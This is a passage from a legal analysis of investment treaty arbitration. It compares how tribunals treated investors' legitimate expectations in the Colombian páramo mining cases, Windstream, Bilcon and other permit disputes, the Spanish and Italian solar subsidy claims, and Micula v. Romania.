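On expropriation, the tribunal held that Eco Oro had acquired a right to exploit the deposit even without an environmental license, because the rights under a concession were generally understood to be indivisible. It accepted that this right might be worthless if the company had almost no chance of a license. But Colombia had issued 67 environmental licenses in areas overlapping páramos, so the tribunal could not say that Eco Oro had no prospect of one. Blanch and Sands nevertheless rejected the claim, over Grigera Naón's dissent, because they found that Colombia had used its police powers, which allow a state to regulate in good faith for public purposes without paying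 compensation.

On FET, Blanch and Grigera Naón formed the majority. They asked whether Colombia had frustrated a legitimate expectation and, if so, whether some aggravating factor made this serious enough to breach the minimum standard. Colombia had granted the concession knowing that it overlapped the páramo. Officials kept encouraging the company and presented it as an example to other foreign miners. The ministries took conflicting positions, and the government failed to complete a boundary that its own law required. It also refused Eco Oro more time for the works plan while extending its own deadlines for drawing the boundary. The majority concluded that this conduct had harmed the company "without serving any apparent legitimate purpose". It also held that the treaty's exception for environmental measures did not release Colombia from paying compensation.

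The tribunal accepted the ban itself as a proper environmental measure, so the fault must lie mainly in the years of indecision around it. The majority made this less clear by also finding that Eco Oro could expect to mine the whole concession.

In *Partial Dissent of Professor Philippe Sands QC*, Sands disagreed with that finding. Canada and Colombia had issued a joint interpretation of the treaty in 2017 that requires the investor to prove any rule of customary law it invokes. He found that Eco Oro had shown neither a general practice of states protecting expectations nor evidence that states considered themselves legally bound to do so. He thought that even if expectations counted, the company needed the "quasi-contractual" commitment that the Glamis tribunal had required, and that general encouragement and the grant of a concession did not amount to one.

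He also found the decision inconsistent. In rejecting the expropriation claim, the tribunal had said that "the most cursory due diligence" would have revealed a possible páramo within the concession and the risk of a ban. The record contained no sign that Eco Oro had done any. Yet the majority allowed the company to rely on an expectation of mining the whole area.

This criticism seems right about the expectation of mining everywhere, but it is weaker against the complaint about indecision. A careful lawyer in 2007 could have warned of a ban, but could hardly have foreseen a decade of contradictory decisions about where it applied. The tribunal made a similar point in its expropriation analysis, where it referred to "immense confusion" in the rules, and Sands dismissed the remark as an assertion without evidence. Even if the remark was correct, the majority still had to show that the confused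 administration was bad enough to breach the minimum standard.

The dispute over damages took almost three more years. In 2021 the tribunal had asked the parties to address the loss of Eco Oro's right to apply for an environmental license, a much smaller loss than that of a working mine. The company sought roughly $700 million, but the award of July 15, 2024, published as ICSID's *Eco Oro Minerals Corp. v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), gave it no damages for the breach. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Eco Oro and Red Eagle Awards* (2024) notes that Sands was in the majority this time. Colombia did have to indemnify the company against certain taxes, according to Mealey's' *ICSID Publishes No-Damages Award In Mining Company Claim Against Colombia* (2024).

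### Red Eagle: the same ban, a different answer

Red Eagle bought eleven mining titles next to Eco Oro's concession between June 2010 and October 2013. It explored for gold and planned a large mine called the Vetas project. In May 2016 the mining agency told Red Eagle that the ban covered 77 percent of one title and a third of another. Red Eagle concluded that the mine as planned was no longer viable. IISD's *Páramos protection-related case decided in favour of Colombia, this time* puts Red Eagle's claim at $87 million plus interest, while UNCTAD's *Red Eagle v. Colombia* records $118 million.

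The tribunal rejected the claim in February 2024. Sands, whom Colombia had appointed again, and the president, Andrés Rigo Sureda, formed the majority. In the award, published by ICSID, they found no evidence of state practice that would make legitimate expectations part of the minimum standard. They held that a state could still breach the standard by breaking a promise, but only if its conduct met the Waste Management test. The majority also adopted the Glamis requirement of a quasi-contractual relationship, but added that such a relationship would not by itself prove a breach.

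Red Eagle's evidence of encouragement was weak under any test. Colombian officials visited Canada between 2009 and 2013 to attract mining companies, but did not address Red Eagle specifically. Officials also attended meetings about the project, but nobody could show what they had said. The mining agency approved the transfer of the titles and converted some of them into concession contracts, which the majority regarded as routine paperwork. The majority was "particularly troubled" that the company had produced no specific evidence of relying on any of this, and considered that failure enough to defeat its argument about expectations.

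The majority also listed eleven reasons why Red Eagle could not have expected to build a large mine. The first was that the ban was already in force when the company bought the titles. Another was that a diligent buyer would have studied the government's rejection of Eco Oro's license application for a neighboring project. The list repeats one in Colombia's pleadings almost word for word. That does not make the reasons wrong, but the award would have been more persuasive if it had explained why the company's contrary evidence failed.

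The majority held that Red Eagle had no vested right that could be expropriated, because its right to mine had always depended on an environmental license or an approved works program. Some of the titles came with environmental management plans, but Colombia said these covered only small-scale mining.

José Martínez de Hoz, whom Red Eagle had appointed, dissented. He agreed that Colombia had a legitimate purpose but found that it had breached the minimum standard from Resolution 2090 onward. His opinion, published by ICSID, sets out evidence from both sides. Red Eagle's expert said that no official exclusion covered the area when the company bought the titles and that the atlas was only a preliminary approximation. A company witness said she had concluded from meetings with the mines minister and other officials that older titles could continue. Colombia answered that she had no documents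 to prove the meetings and that Red Eagle's own consultant had warned the company about the páramo.

Martínez de Hoz would not have awarded a sum on the existing evidence either. He thought Red Eagle had lost an opportunity to pursue the mine but had never valued that opportunity separately, and that a further phase of the arbitration might have produced a valuation.

### Which differences were factual and which were legal

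| | Eco Oro | Red Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Date of investment | First permit in 1994, concession contract in February 2007 | Titles bought between June 2010 and October 2013 |
| The ban at that date | Not yet enacted, though a careful investor could have foreseen it | In force since February 2010 |
| Rights held | Concession contract, but no environmental license for the mine or approved works plan | Mining titles, some with plans for small-scale mining, but no license for a large mine |
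| Official encouragement | Extensions, national-interest status, praise to other foreign miners | Promotional visits to Canada, meetings, routine approvals |
| Test for a breach of FET | A frustrated expectation and an aggravating factor | Arbitrary or grossly unfair conduct; an expectation needs at least a quasi-contractual relationship |
| Was the right to mine vested? | Yes | No |
| Decision on FET | Breach, by two votes to one | No breach, by two votes to one |

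The most important factual difference is when each company acquired its rights. Eco Oro received its concession from the state three years before the ban, while Red Eagle bought its titles from earlier holders when the ban was already public. The encouragement also differed, since officials had singled out Eco Oro's project by name. They also put Eco Oro in an impossible position by demanding a works plan for a site whose boundaries nobody had fixed.

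The tribunals also differed on the law. The Eco Oro majority treated expectations as central to FET even under a clause tied to the minimum standard, while the Red Eagle majority denied that they had any special place there. Neither company had the environmental license it needed, but the Eco Oro tribunal still found a vested right under Colombian law, and the Red Eagle tribunal did not. In Eco Oro, Blanch and Grigera Naón regarded the conflict between ministries as arbitrary. The Red Eagle majority thought that a government weighing the environment against mining may change direction over time, and that some uncertainty is inevitable while it does so. It counted the publication of draft maps in Colombia's favor, as a sign of openness.

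Imagining each company before the other's tribunal helps separate the two kinds of difference. Eco Oro would probably have lost before the Red Eagle majority, which required a quasi-contractual promise about the páramo, because national-interest status and general praise do not amount to one. The difference in legal standard therefore mattered a great deal. It is harder to guess how Red Eagle would have fared before the Eco Oro majority. It bought after the ban, but the same moving boundary affected it, and one arbitrator did find a breach on its facts. The Red Eagle majority could have explained how much each difference mattered, but, as IISD points out, it neither addressed the conflict with Eco Oro nor distinguished the earlier case.

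Colombia won against Red Eagle but paid about $2.9 million for its own defense. It also had to reimburse the company $461,119 for half the arbitration costs, because it had ignored the tribunal's requests to pay its share in advance.

### The third claim

Galway Gold, which changed its name to Montauk Metals shortly before the award, also planned a large gold mine in the area. It claimed $180 million. A tribunal of Eduardo Siqueiros, Alfredo Bullard and Brigitte Stern unanimously dismissed the whole case on June 7, 2024, according to *Latham Achieves Second Consecutive Victory for the Republic of Colombia*, a statement by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that defended the country. Velasco (2025), in *Montauk Metals Inc v Colombia*, reports that the tribunal treated the ban as a legitimate use of police powers. Colombia again had to repay its share of the arbitration costs, according to italaw's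 *Montauk Metals Inc. v. Republic of Colombia*.

Colombia had tried to submit the new Red Eagle award to the tribunal that March, but the arbitrators replied that this was unnecessary because the award was public. Palotas (2025) uses the three cases to test an idea Stern herself proposed in 2020, that tribunals free to contradict each other can correct mistakes quickly and may eventually agree. The sequence fits the idea fairly well, but three cases with different facts are weak evidence. Eight people sat on the three tribunals, Sands twice, and three of them thought Colombia had breached the minimum standard. None of the companies received damages for the loss of its mine.

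### Windstream: a moratorium that nobody resolved

Windstream Energy, an American company, had a stronger assurance than any of the miners. In 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario created a feed-in tariff, under which its public power authority guaranteed renewable producers an above-market price for a set period. In 2010 Windstream's subsidiary obtained a contract for a 300-megawatt wind farm off Wolfe Island. Windstream put the contract's value at $5.2 billion. The company posted CAD 6 million as security but still needed several permits and access to public land.

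On February 11, 2011, Ontario imposed a moratorium on offshore wind, saying it needed more scientific research. Windstream's contract remained in force, but the company could not meet its May 2017 completion date. Windstream brought a NAFTA claim for about CAD 475 million. It argued that the province had acted for political reasons and had no intention of doing the research, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. It also said that officials had encouraged it to invest and had promised that the moratorium would not penalize it, according to National Law Review's *Windstream v. Canada*. Canada replied that Windstream had always known of the scientific uncertainty and that a pause to study it was ordinary policymaking.

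In September 2016 the tribunal found a breach of FET, but on narrower grounds than Windstream had argued. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Ontario was at fault for not clearing up the uncertainty its moratorium had created. The province could pause offshore wind, but not leave a company with a live contract, a deposit and a fixed deadline in uncertainty for years. The tribunal awarded CAD 25.2 million in damages and CAD 2.9 million toward legal costs, and Ontario paid in 2017.

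The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because the contract was still formally in force and the deposit was intact. It noted that the parties were still free to revive the project and renegotiate the terms. Windstream took this as encouragement and looked for new investors. It says Ontario ignored its requests to talk. In February 2020 the power authority's successor terminated the contract, and Windstream began a second arbitration for up to CAD 333 million. Windstream argued that the province had now destroyed an investment it had previously only damaged.

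The second tribunal rejected every claim in April 2026. In *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026), it held both sides to the first tribunal's findings of fact and found no further breach. Each side paid its own legal fees.

Windstream failed to prove expropriation in the first case partly because its contract still existed, and then received nothing when the contract ended. That outcome looks harsh, but Windstream had already been compensated for being left in limbo, and it resumed work under a contract whose completion date the first tribunal had said it could not meet. A company in that position needs a new government commitment before it spends more, because a tribunal's remark that the parties may renegotiate does not oblige the state to agree.

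### When a pause becomes a breach

Windstream and Red Eagle both claimed under the minimum standard of treatment, and in both cases the government left a question unresolved for years. Windstream seems to have won its first case mainly because it already had a contract with Ontario. The moratorium stopped the project while the contract's deadline still applied, and only the province and its power authority could resolve the conflict. Red Eagle had no comparable agreement and had bought its titles knowing that the rules were unsettled.

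A government that says it is pausing a project to wait for research should commission the research and set a date for a decision. While the pause lasts, it should also suspend any of the developer's duties that depend on the outcome. Colombia suspended Eco Oro's duties at first, and the majority counted its later refusal to keep doing so against it. A government that has decided never to allow the project is usually better off saying so, since a clear refusal at least lets the company stop spending.

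Even when a government handles a pause well, a developer can lose its financing or its place in the queue for a grid connection. A tribunal that treats FET as a rule about conduct, and so looks only at the government's diligence, would leave that loss with the company. An investor with no promise about timing therefore bears most of the cost of delay.

Changes to the rules for a whole industry are even harder to challenge. *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors’ 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (Mealey's, July 2026) reported that another tribunal had unanimously rejected investors' Energy Charter Treaty claim over new German wind power regulations.

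### Invitations, refusals and revoked permits

Bilcon v. Canada is the clearest case of officials inviting a project and then refusing it. An American family in the concrete business planned a quarry and shipping terminal at Whites Point in Nova Scotia, and provincial officials encouraged it. In 2007 a joint federal and provincial review panel recommended rejecting the project, largely because the quarry conflicted with what the panel called the community's core values, and both governments followed the recommendation.

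In 2015 a NAFTA tribunal held by majority that Canada had breached the minimum standard of treatment. The majority based its finding partly on the officials' encouragement and partly on the panel's review. The panel had relied on a criterion about which the company had no fair notice, and had not carried out the analysis of environmental effects that Canadian law required. The dissenting arbitrator, Donald McRae, thought the panel had at most made an error of Canadian law, which the company could have challenged in a Canadian court. He feared that the decision would discourage governments from giving weight to a community's views.

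McRae's objection is serious, because a breach of the minimum standard is supposed to require far more than a mistake in applying a statute. The majority answered that officials had led these investors to expect an assessment on the usual legal terms and then judged them on different ones. On that reading, Canada owed the company a fair hearing but did not have to approve the quarry. The compensation fits this reading, since the family claimed at least $443 million and the tribunal awarded $7 million in 2019.

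Infinito Gold, a Canadian company, got further through the permit sequence than Bilcon or Eco Oro. Costa Rica granted it a concession for an open-pit gold mine at Las Crucitas and declared the project to be in the national interest. Costa Rican courts later annulled the concession, and the legislature banned new open-pit mines. In 2021 an ICSID tribunal found that Costa Rica had breached FET by applying the ban to the project, which removed any chance to reapply. The tribunal did not treat the annulment as a breach. Infinito had claimed about $321 million but received nothing because it could not show what the lost chance was worth.

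Lone Pine v. Canada arose from a 2011 Quebec law that revoked all oil and gas exploration licenses beneath the St. Lawrence River without compensating the holders. Lone Pine, an American company that had hoped to extract shale gas there by fracking, claimed CAD 118.9 million under NAFTA. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2022. It accepted that Quebec wanted to protect the river, and found no promise to Lone Pine that the area would stay open to drilling. An exploration license gives no right to produce gas, so revoking one is not necessarily a stronger basis for a claim than refusing an application.

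Gabriel Resources, another Canadian company, tried for well over a decade to develop a gold mine at Roșia Montană in Romania. It had a mining license and a state-owned partner in the project company, but never obtained the environmental permit. In 2013 the government sent parliament a special bill to allow the mine, and parliament rejected it after large protests. Gabriel claimed about $3.3 billion before interest, arguing that politicians had blocked a project that met the legal requirements. An ICSID tribunal dismissed the claim by majority in 2024. State participation in a project does not bind the authority that grants the environmental permit or the parliament that the government asks for a new law, even though it can look like the strongest encouragement of all because the government stands to profit from the mine.

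The table lists the nine decisions on these projects. Sums exclude interest and legal costs where possible and are in US dollars unless marked CAD.

| Case | The halt | The assurance | Result on FET | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eco Oro v. Colombia | Mining ban with an unsettled boundary | Concession, extensions, national-interest status | Breach | Roughly $700 million | No damages |
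| Red Eagle v. Colombia | The same ban | General promotion and routine approvals | No breach | $87 million or $118 million, depending on the source | Nothing |
| Montauk (Galway Gold) v. Colombia | The same ban | None that the tribunal found sufficient | No breach | $180 million | Nothing |
| Windstream v. Canada, first claim | Offshore wind moratorium | Feed-in tariff contract | Breach, for leaving the project in limbo | About CAD 475 million | CAD 25.2 million |
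| Windstream v. Canada, second claim | Continued moratorium and end of the contract | The same contract and an alleged promise to freeze it | No further breach | Up to CAD 333 million | Nothing |
| Bilcon v. Canada | Refusal after an environmental review | Encouragement by provincial officials | Breach | At least $443 million | $7 million |
| Infinito Gold v. Costa Rica | Annulled concession, then a ban on open-pit mining | Concession and national-interest status | Breach, for applying the ban | About $321 million | No damages |
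| Lone Pine v. Canada | Law revoking exploration licenses | Exploration license only | No breach | CAD 118.9 million | Nothing |
| Gabriel Resources v. Romania | Environmental permit never issued, special bill rejected | Mining license and a state-owned partner | No breach | About $3.3 billion | Nothing |

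## Subsidies withdrawn after the money was spent

Unlike Windstream, which never built its wind farm, the owners of Spain's solar plants did build and kept selling electricity, but for far less than the government had originally offered. Foreign owners brought more than fifty claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, nearly all about the same few decrees. Chen Yu starts from these cases in *Disentangling Legal Stability from Legitimate Expectations* because tribunals reached inconsistent results on mostly identical facts. That makes the cases unusually good evidence of how much an investor may expect from a law that offers money to anyone who builds.

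### How Spain attracted the investors

Spain's electricity law of 1997 put renewable producers in a "special regime" and entitled them to a reasonable rate of return, without giving a figure. In May 2007 the government set actual prices in Royal Decree 661/2007. Jack Biggs describes its terms in *The Scope of Investors Legitimate Expectations under the FET Standard*. A producer could sell its whole output at a fixed feed-in tariff, or sell on the market and receive a premium on top. The tariff rose with inflation and ran for 25 years. To qualify, the owner had to enter the plant on an official register.

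The tariff for most solar panels was more than 40 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times the wholesale price that year. A solar plant costs a lot to build and little to run, so an owner who knows the price for 25 years can forecast the plant's income and borrow against it.

Under the decree, the government would review the tariffs in 2010, but Article 44(3) exempted existing plants from the revised rates. A press release issued with the decree called this exemption a guarantee that "provides legal safety for the producer".

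Spain had planned for 371 megawatts of solar panels by 2010, but the offer drew more than 3,000 by the end of 2008, because any plant that registered before a deadline in September 2008 got the tariff. A second decree, Royal Decree 1578/2008, offered less to later plants and stated that the government might amend their payments in 2012, so their owners had a weaker basis for expecting the rates to last.

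### The tariff deficit and the repeal

The Spanish government held regulated electricity charges below the approved costs of the system, which included the grid and the subsidies. Utilities financed the shortfall, and the state recognized it as a debt for future consumers to repay. This tariff deficit began around 2000, well before the solar boom. Solar payments then enlarged it while a recession reduced demand for electricity, and by 2013 the accumulated debt had reached about €30 billion.

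The government cut its support in stages.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Limits on the hours of production that earned the subsidy, and a fee for access to the grid |
| December 2012 | A 7 percent tax on electricity production |
| February 2013 | An end to the premium option, and a less generous inflation adjustment |
| July 2013 | Repeal of the 2007 decree, for existing plants too |
| June 2014 | Detailed rates for the replacement scheme |

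Under the scheme that replaced the tariff, a plant sells at the market price and receives a "special payment". The government calculates the payment from the costs of building and running a hypothetical standard plant. It initially set the payment to give that plant a pre-tax return of about 7.4 percent over its whole life. An owner who had spent more than the standard plant's cost would earn less than that. The calculation also counted past income, so an older plant that had done well under the tariff could receive less from then on.

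While it was cutting subsidies, the government renewed its promise to some producers. In late 2010 it agreed on cuts with the owners of solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to produce steam for a turbine, and a new decree repeated that later tariff revisions would not affect plants already registered. Those owners could therefore cite an assurance that Spain gave when it already knew about the deficit.

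### General law creates no promise

Charanne v. Spain was the first of these claims to reach an award. A Dutch company and a Luxembourg company, both shareholders in a Spanish solar group, claimed about €17.6 million and challenged only the 2010 measures. A tribunal sitting in Madrid rejected the claim by majority in its *Final Award* (2016).

The majority accepted that the decrees addressed a limited group of producers, but held that they were general rules. Treating them as a commitment to each producer would have put too great a limit on the state's power to regulate. Registration was a condition for payment and did not create a contract. Spain's Supreme Court had also ruled before the investment that producers had no right to an unchanged tariff, and a careful investor would have found those rulings.

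The majority held that an investor may expect a state not to change its rules unreasonably, disproportionately or against the public interest, but found that the 2010 measures did not breach this standard. According to CMS's *Solar investors lose out in Spanish Energy Charter Treaty decision*, the measures left the plant profitable at a reduced rate, so the expropriation claim also failed. The investors received nothing and had to pay about €1.3 million of Spain's costs.

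Charanne concerned the mildest cuts, so it is a weak guide to how tribunals would treat the repeal of 2013. Stadtwerke München, a utility owned by the city of Munich, challenged that repeal with other German companies. Together they owned Andasol 3, a solar thermal plant in Andalusia. The tribunal consisted of Jeswald Salacuse, Kaj Hobér and Zachary Douglas, the scholar who had criticized the Tecmed formula. In ICSID's *Award* (2019), the majority held that a prudent investor could not have expected the 2007 rates to last for the plant's life, since the law behind the decree promised only a reasonable return and Spain had changed its support schemes before. It also considered the reforms a rational response to the deficit. The companies lost all their claims and owed €2.3 million toward Spain's legal fees and $362,237 toward its arbitration costs, according to IISD's *In a new ICSID award,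 Spain’s reforms of the renewable energy sector*.

In his *Dissenting Opinion*, Hobér found a breach of FET and would have awarded full compensation. The dissenting arbitrator in Charanne likewise thought that an expectation can rest on the law in force when the investor commits its money.

The wording of the decree supports their position. Besides publishing a price, Spain said what would happen to existing plants when the price changed, and it said so to get people to build. The usual answer is that Article 44(3) exempted those plants only from the periodic reviews described in the same article and left the government free to repeal the whole decree. That reading is possible but strange, since it would protect an owner against a small revision but not against repeal. The better defense is the familiar one that a government can replace its decrees unless a stabilization clause prevents it.

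### No overhaul of the regime

The Energy Charter Treaty has an autonomous FET clause, and the same article requires states to create "stable, equitable, favourable and transparent conditions" for investors. Many tribunals concluded from this that Spain could adjust its subsidy scheme but could not replace it for plants already built.

Spain first lost in Eiser v. Spain, decided in May 2017. Eiser, an infrastructure fund, had invested in three solar thermal plants. The tribunal found that the treaty did not freeze Spanish law, and that Eiser could not have expected the 2007 tariff to stay exactly as it was. But it found that the treaty did protect Eiser against a fundamental change made without regard to existing investments. The tribunal objected particularly to basing the new payments on a hypothetical standard plant, because Eiser's plants had cost more than that and their owners had borrowed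 on the basis of the old tariff.

The tribunal awarded €128 million, at most half of what the investors sought. Unlike the Tecmed tribunal, it accepted a valuation based on forecast income. According to *Spain's Winning Streak in ECT Arbitration on Renewable Energy* (2017), it reasoned that a power plant is a simple business whose output and costs are easy to predict.

An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2020 because one arbitrator had not disclosed his past work with the investors' damages experts, a ground unrelated to expectations. The investors filed again, and in October 2025 a divided tribunal found a breach and awarded them more than twice the original amount, according to Mealey's *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission* (2025).

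In Antin v. Spain (2018), the claimants bought into Andasol 1 and 2 in 2011, a few months after Spain repeated its assurance to solar thermal plants. The tribunal held that a state may modify its rules but may not suddenly remove the essential features of a scheme on which investors relied. The compensation was €101 million, according to a list of awards by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

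Novenergia, a Luxembourg fund with eight solar panel plants, recovered €53.3 million of the €61.3 million it claimed. The tribunal thought that the 2007 decree and the way Spain had advertised it naturally created an expectation of no radical change, so Novenergia did not need a personal commitment. The Charanne majority had considered similar promotional brochures too general to create a legitimate expectation.

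Some tribunals went further and protected the tariff itself. Ali (2022), in *Tribunal finds Spain's changes to its regulatory regime to have violated investors' legitimate expectations*, writes that the tribunal in Kruck v. Spain gave no weight to press reports or to the advice of the investors' Spanish lawyer, because neither came from the state. The tribunal said a law could create an expectation only if its text clearly showed that the state was committing itself not to use its legislative power in a particular way. It found such a commitment in Spain's laws because they invited investment on the basis of guaranteed stability.

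An investor can win on this basis without recovering its investment, as 9REN v. Spain shows. The Luxembourg company 9REN paid €211 million for Spanish renewable businesses in April 2008. The tribunal awarded it €41.76 million and dismissed its expropriation claim (Tripathi, 2019, *Spain held liable for breach of FET under the ECT*).

If a government had written to an individual plant, a tribunal could avoid deciding whether general law alone can create legitimate expectations. In Masdar v. Spain (2018), the ministry had confirmed to each plant's operating company that the 2007 terms applied for the plant's working life. Assurances of this kind usually rank among the strongest, and the tribunal treated this one as a specific commitment.

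The idea that investors may expect no overhaul has two weaknesses. It is vague, since nobody can say in advance how many small cuts make an overhaul, and it requires arbitrators to judge a policy that involves many interests at once. Chen Yu argues that support for renewable energy needs periodic adjustment as technology gets cheaper and costs to consumers rise, and that tribunals are poorly equipped to second-guess the result. He would ignore investors' expectations and ask only whether the change was reasonable and proportionate, with considerable deference to the state. In his *Dissent on Liability and Quantum* in OperaFund v. Spain, Philippe Sands, the arbitrator who sided with Colombia in the mining cases, declined to hold Spain liable, though his colleagues did.

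Falling costs are a good reason to pay less to new plants, but they don't help an owner who bought panels at 2008 prices, and Spain could have limited its deepest cuts to new projects. The deficit is a more serious justification. New projects had not caused it, so any real saving had to come from existing plants, consumers or taxpayers. The investors' best answer is the Eiser tribunal's, which concerned the method of the cuts more than the amount. Spain could have reduced payments while taking account of what each owner had actually spent and borrowed.

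### Only a reasonable return

A third group of tribunals protected investors' reasonable return, the only thing the 1997 law had promised. In PV Investors v. Spain (2020), a large group of solar investors claimed about €1.9 billion, measured mainly against the old tariff. The tribunal rejected that measure because it saw the tariff as a means of delivering a reasonable return and thought Spain could change the means. The Total tribunal had reasoned in much the same way about Argentina's Gas Law.

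The tribunal then compared the plants' expected lifetime returns with a benchmark of around 7 percent after tax, and awarded compensation to the owners whose returns fell below it. The compensation totaled €91.1 million, less than 5 percent of the main claim.

In RREEF v. Spain, the tribunal also limited the investors' expectation to a reasonable return, which it derived from the cost of capital plus a margin. It found a separate breach in the way Spain had counted past earnings against future payments. RREEF, an infrastructure fund, had claimed about €441 million. It received €59.6 million, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025).

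The obvious complaint is that this approach rewrites the bargain. Spain offered a price, and owners took the risk that their plants would cost too much or produce too little. If they may keep only a reasonable return when their plants do well, they have borne that risk without the matching reward. The approach also relies heavily on a benchmark figure that appears nowhere in the 1997 law.

Tribunals can fairly reply that a diligent buyer could have found the number, because Spain's public plan for renewable energy used a return of about 7 percent when the government designed its tariffs. Their reply on risk is weaker. A lawyer who read the decree together with the law would have noticed that the law guaranteed only the return, but an investor who read the press release would have thought it guaranteed the price. The approach suits a government that must save money and an arbitrator who doubts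 that either side should bear the whole loss, which may explain its appeal.

According to IISD's *Tribunal rules in favour of claimants in another Spanish solar dispute*, the tribunal in RWE v. Spain awarded two subsidiaries of the German company RWE just over €28 million, and one arbitrator dissented because he thought his colleagues had given too much weight to Spain's right to regulate.

The claims over the Andasol complex show how much depended on the tribunal. Antin and RREEF bought stakes in the same two plants in the same year. The Antin tribunal protected the essential features of the old scheme, while the RREEF tribunal protected only a reasonable return. The owners of Andasol 3 next door recovered nothing. They differed from Antin in a real way, because they had invested before Spain repeated its assurance in 2010. There is no such difference between Antin and RREEF. The amounts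 awarded to those two are hard to compare because RREEF's claim also covered other plants.

### One plant under each answer

Tribunals usually calculate a loss by comparing values in two scenarios. ICSID's *DCM Energy v. Spain, Award* (2025) defines these as the "actual scenario", in which the state took the disputed measures, and the "but-for scenario", in which it did not. The investor's legitimate expectations determine what belongs in the but-for scenario.

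A hypothetical plant costs €10 million to build. Under the tariff, it would earn €1.2 million a year after running costs for 25 years, a return of about 11 percent. After five years the state repeals the tariff, and income falls to €600,000 a year for the remaining 20 years. The example leaves out tax, debt and inflation, and discounts future income at 7 percent, so one euro a year for 20 years is worth €10.59 at the date of the repeal.

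| What the owner could expect | But-for income per year | Loss per year | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because general law creates no promise | None relevant | None | €0 |
| The tariff itself | €1,200,000 | €600,000 | €6.36 million |
| No overhaul, if a 15 percent cut would have been lawful | €1,020,000 | €420,000 | €4.45 million |
| A return of 7 percent over the plant's life | About €672,500 | About €72,500 | €0.77 million |

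The last figure is small because the calculation includes the five years before the repeal, when the plant earned €1.2 million a year. The plant therefore needs only about €672,500 a year afterward to reach 7 percent overall.

Compensation is also very sensitive to the rate of return the tribunal considers reasonable. With the cut, the plant still returns about 6.3 percent over its life, so the owner gets nothing if the benchmark is 6 percent. If the tribunal uses 8 percent as both the benchmark and the discount rate, the owner gets €1.76 million, so two tribunals could agree completely on the law and still differ by that amount.

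The row on overhauls shows a gap in the reasoning of some awards. If an investor may expect only that the state will not abolish the scheme, then it had to accept the deepest cut that would have been lawful, and its loss should be measured from the payments left after that cut. Several tribunals have instead compared the new payments with the full old tariff, which gives the investor the stability it supposedly could not expect. But the deepest lawful cut is hard to determine, because there is no market price or statute from which to work it out.

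### Italy's letters and contracts

Italian owners had more to rely on than Spanish owners, who had a decree and an entry in a register. From 2003 Italy paid solar producers a bonus on their electricity through a state-owned company, GSE, and later decrees guaranteed the rate for 20 years. When a plant qualified, GSE wrote to its owner to confirm the rate. Biggs reproduces one letter that named the plant, set the tariff at €0.3460 per kilowatt-hour and described it as constant for the 20 years. GSE also signed a contract with each producer. One contract fixed a rate of €0.3140 from April 29, 2011, to April 28, 2031.

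Consumers paid for the subsidies, and in 2014 the government decided they were paying too much. It gave the owners of larger plants three choices: a lower tariff spread over 24 years, a lower tariff until 2019 followed by a higher one, or a flat reduction for the rest of the 20 years. The flat reduction was 6 to 8 percent, depending on the plant's size. Producers also had to pay a new annual administration fee.

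Tribunals split on the Italian solar claims, although Italy should have lost them all on the usual ranking of assurances. Its letters gave named plants an exact price and an end date, which is about as specific as a promise can be. Investors won on that basis in Greentech (2018) and CEF Energia (2019), where the tribunals treated the letters and contracts as commitments to the particular producer. Italy won in Belenergia (2019) and SunReserve (2020). In September 2020 two ICSID tribunals decided Italian solar claims ten days apart, Eskosol for Italy and ESPF for the investors.

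Tribunals that ruled for Italy saw the letters and contracts as paperwork that carried out the decrees and could change with them. GSE could not negotiate the price, and every producer in the same category got the same terms. The tribunals also noted that the cut was small, and an owner who loses 8 percent of a generous tariff still has a good business.

That second point seems to explain more of the split than the first. If breaking a specific promise is itself unfair, the size of the cut affects only the damages, and Italy owes its producers 8 percent. If FET concerns whether the state's conduct as a whole was fair, a modest cut with a choice of options is easy to defend even though it breaks a promise. Italy gave stronger assurances than Spain but imposed a milder measure, so the two countries' cases together help distinguish these views in a way that neither country's would alone. National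 courts also had to choose between these views when producers challenged similar cuts.

### Micula and the promise of ten years

Romania promised investors incentives for a fixed period, then withdrew them early for a reason that had little to do with cost. In 1998 it offered incentives to companies that invested in poor regions, including an exemption from customs duties on imported raw materials. It designated one such region in the northwest for ten years from April 1999. Ioan and Viorel Micula, Swedish brothers born in Romania, built a food and drinks business there, and their companies received certificates confirming that they qualified.

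Romania was then negotiating to join the European Union, whose institutions regarded the incentives as unlawful state aid. Romania withdrew most of them in February 2005, four years early. The companies still had to meet the obligations they had accepted in return, such as keeping their investment in the region.

In December 2013 a majority of an ICSID tribunal held that Romania had breached FET under its treaty with Sweden. The tribunal accepted that Romania had acted for a rational purpose, but found that the scheme and the certificates together had led these investors to expect the incentives for the full ten years, and that the brothers had built their business around them. It also found that Romania had failed to tell them in good time that the incentives would end early. The award came to about $250 million with interest, and the UK Supreme Court allowed its enforcement in 2020, according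 to Wolters Kluwer's *States Comply Less With Investment Treaty Arbitration Awards*.

Micula is stronger than most of the Spanish claims because the certificates identified the companies and the fixed term meant that the tribunal did not have to decide what level of support was reasonable. It is weaker in that anyone investing in Romania around 2000 could see that the country wanted to join the Union and would have to adopt its rules. The Parkerings tribunal had held a parking company that invested in Lithuania to that kind of foresight. The best way to reconcile the two decisions is that Lithuania had never promised the company stable laws, while Romania made its promise when it was already seeking to join the Union.

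### Wins, losses and unpaid awards

Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2024), an answer to parliament dated April 12, counted 52 arbitrations under the Energy Charter Treaty. Spain had won 14, lost 25 at least in part, and was awaiting decisions in 13. Investors had claimed €9.0 billion in the decided cases. The government calculated that it had avoided paying 84 percent of this, which leaves about €1.44 billion.

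The percentage overstates Spain's success, because investors choose how much to claim, and PV Investors alone accounts for about a fifth of the €9.0 billion. The government's 14 wins also include annulments, after which an investor can file again, as Eiser did. Some other wins involved no ruling on investors' expectations. *España gana dos laudos de energías renovables por falta de jurisdicción* (2024), a statement by Spain's environment ministry (MITECO), announced two further wins that October, over claims worth more than €72 million, in which the tribunals decided only that they had no jurisdiction.

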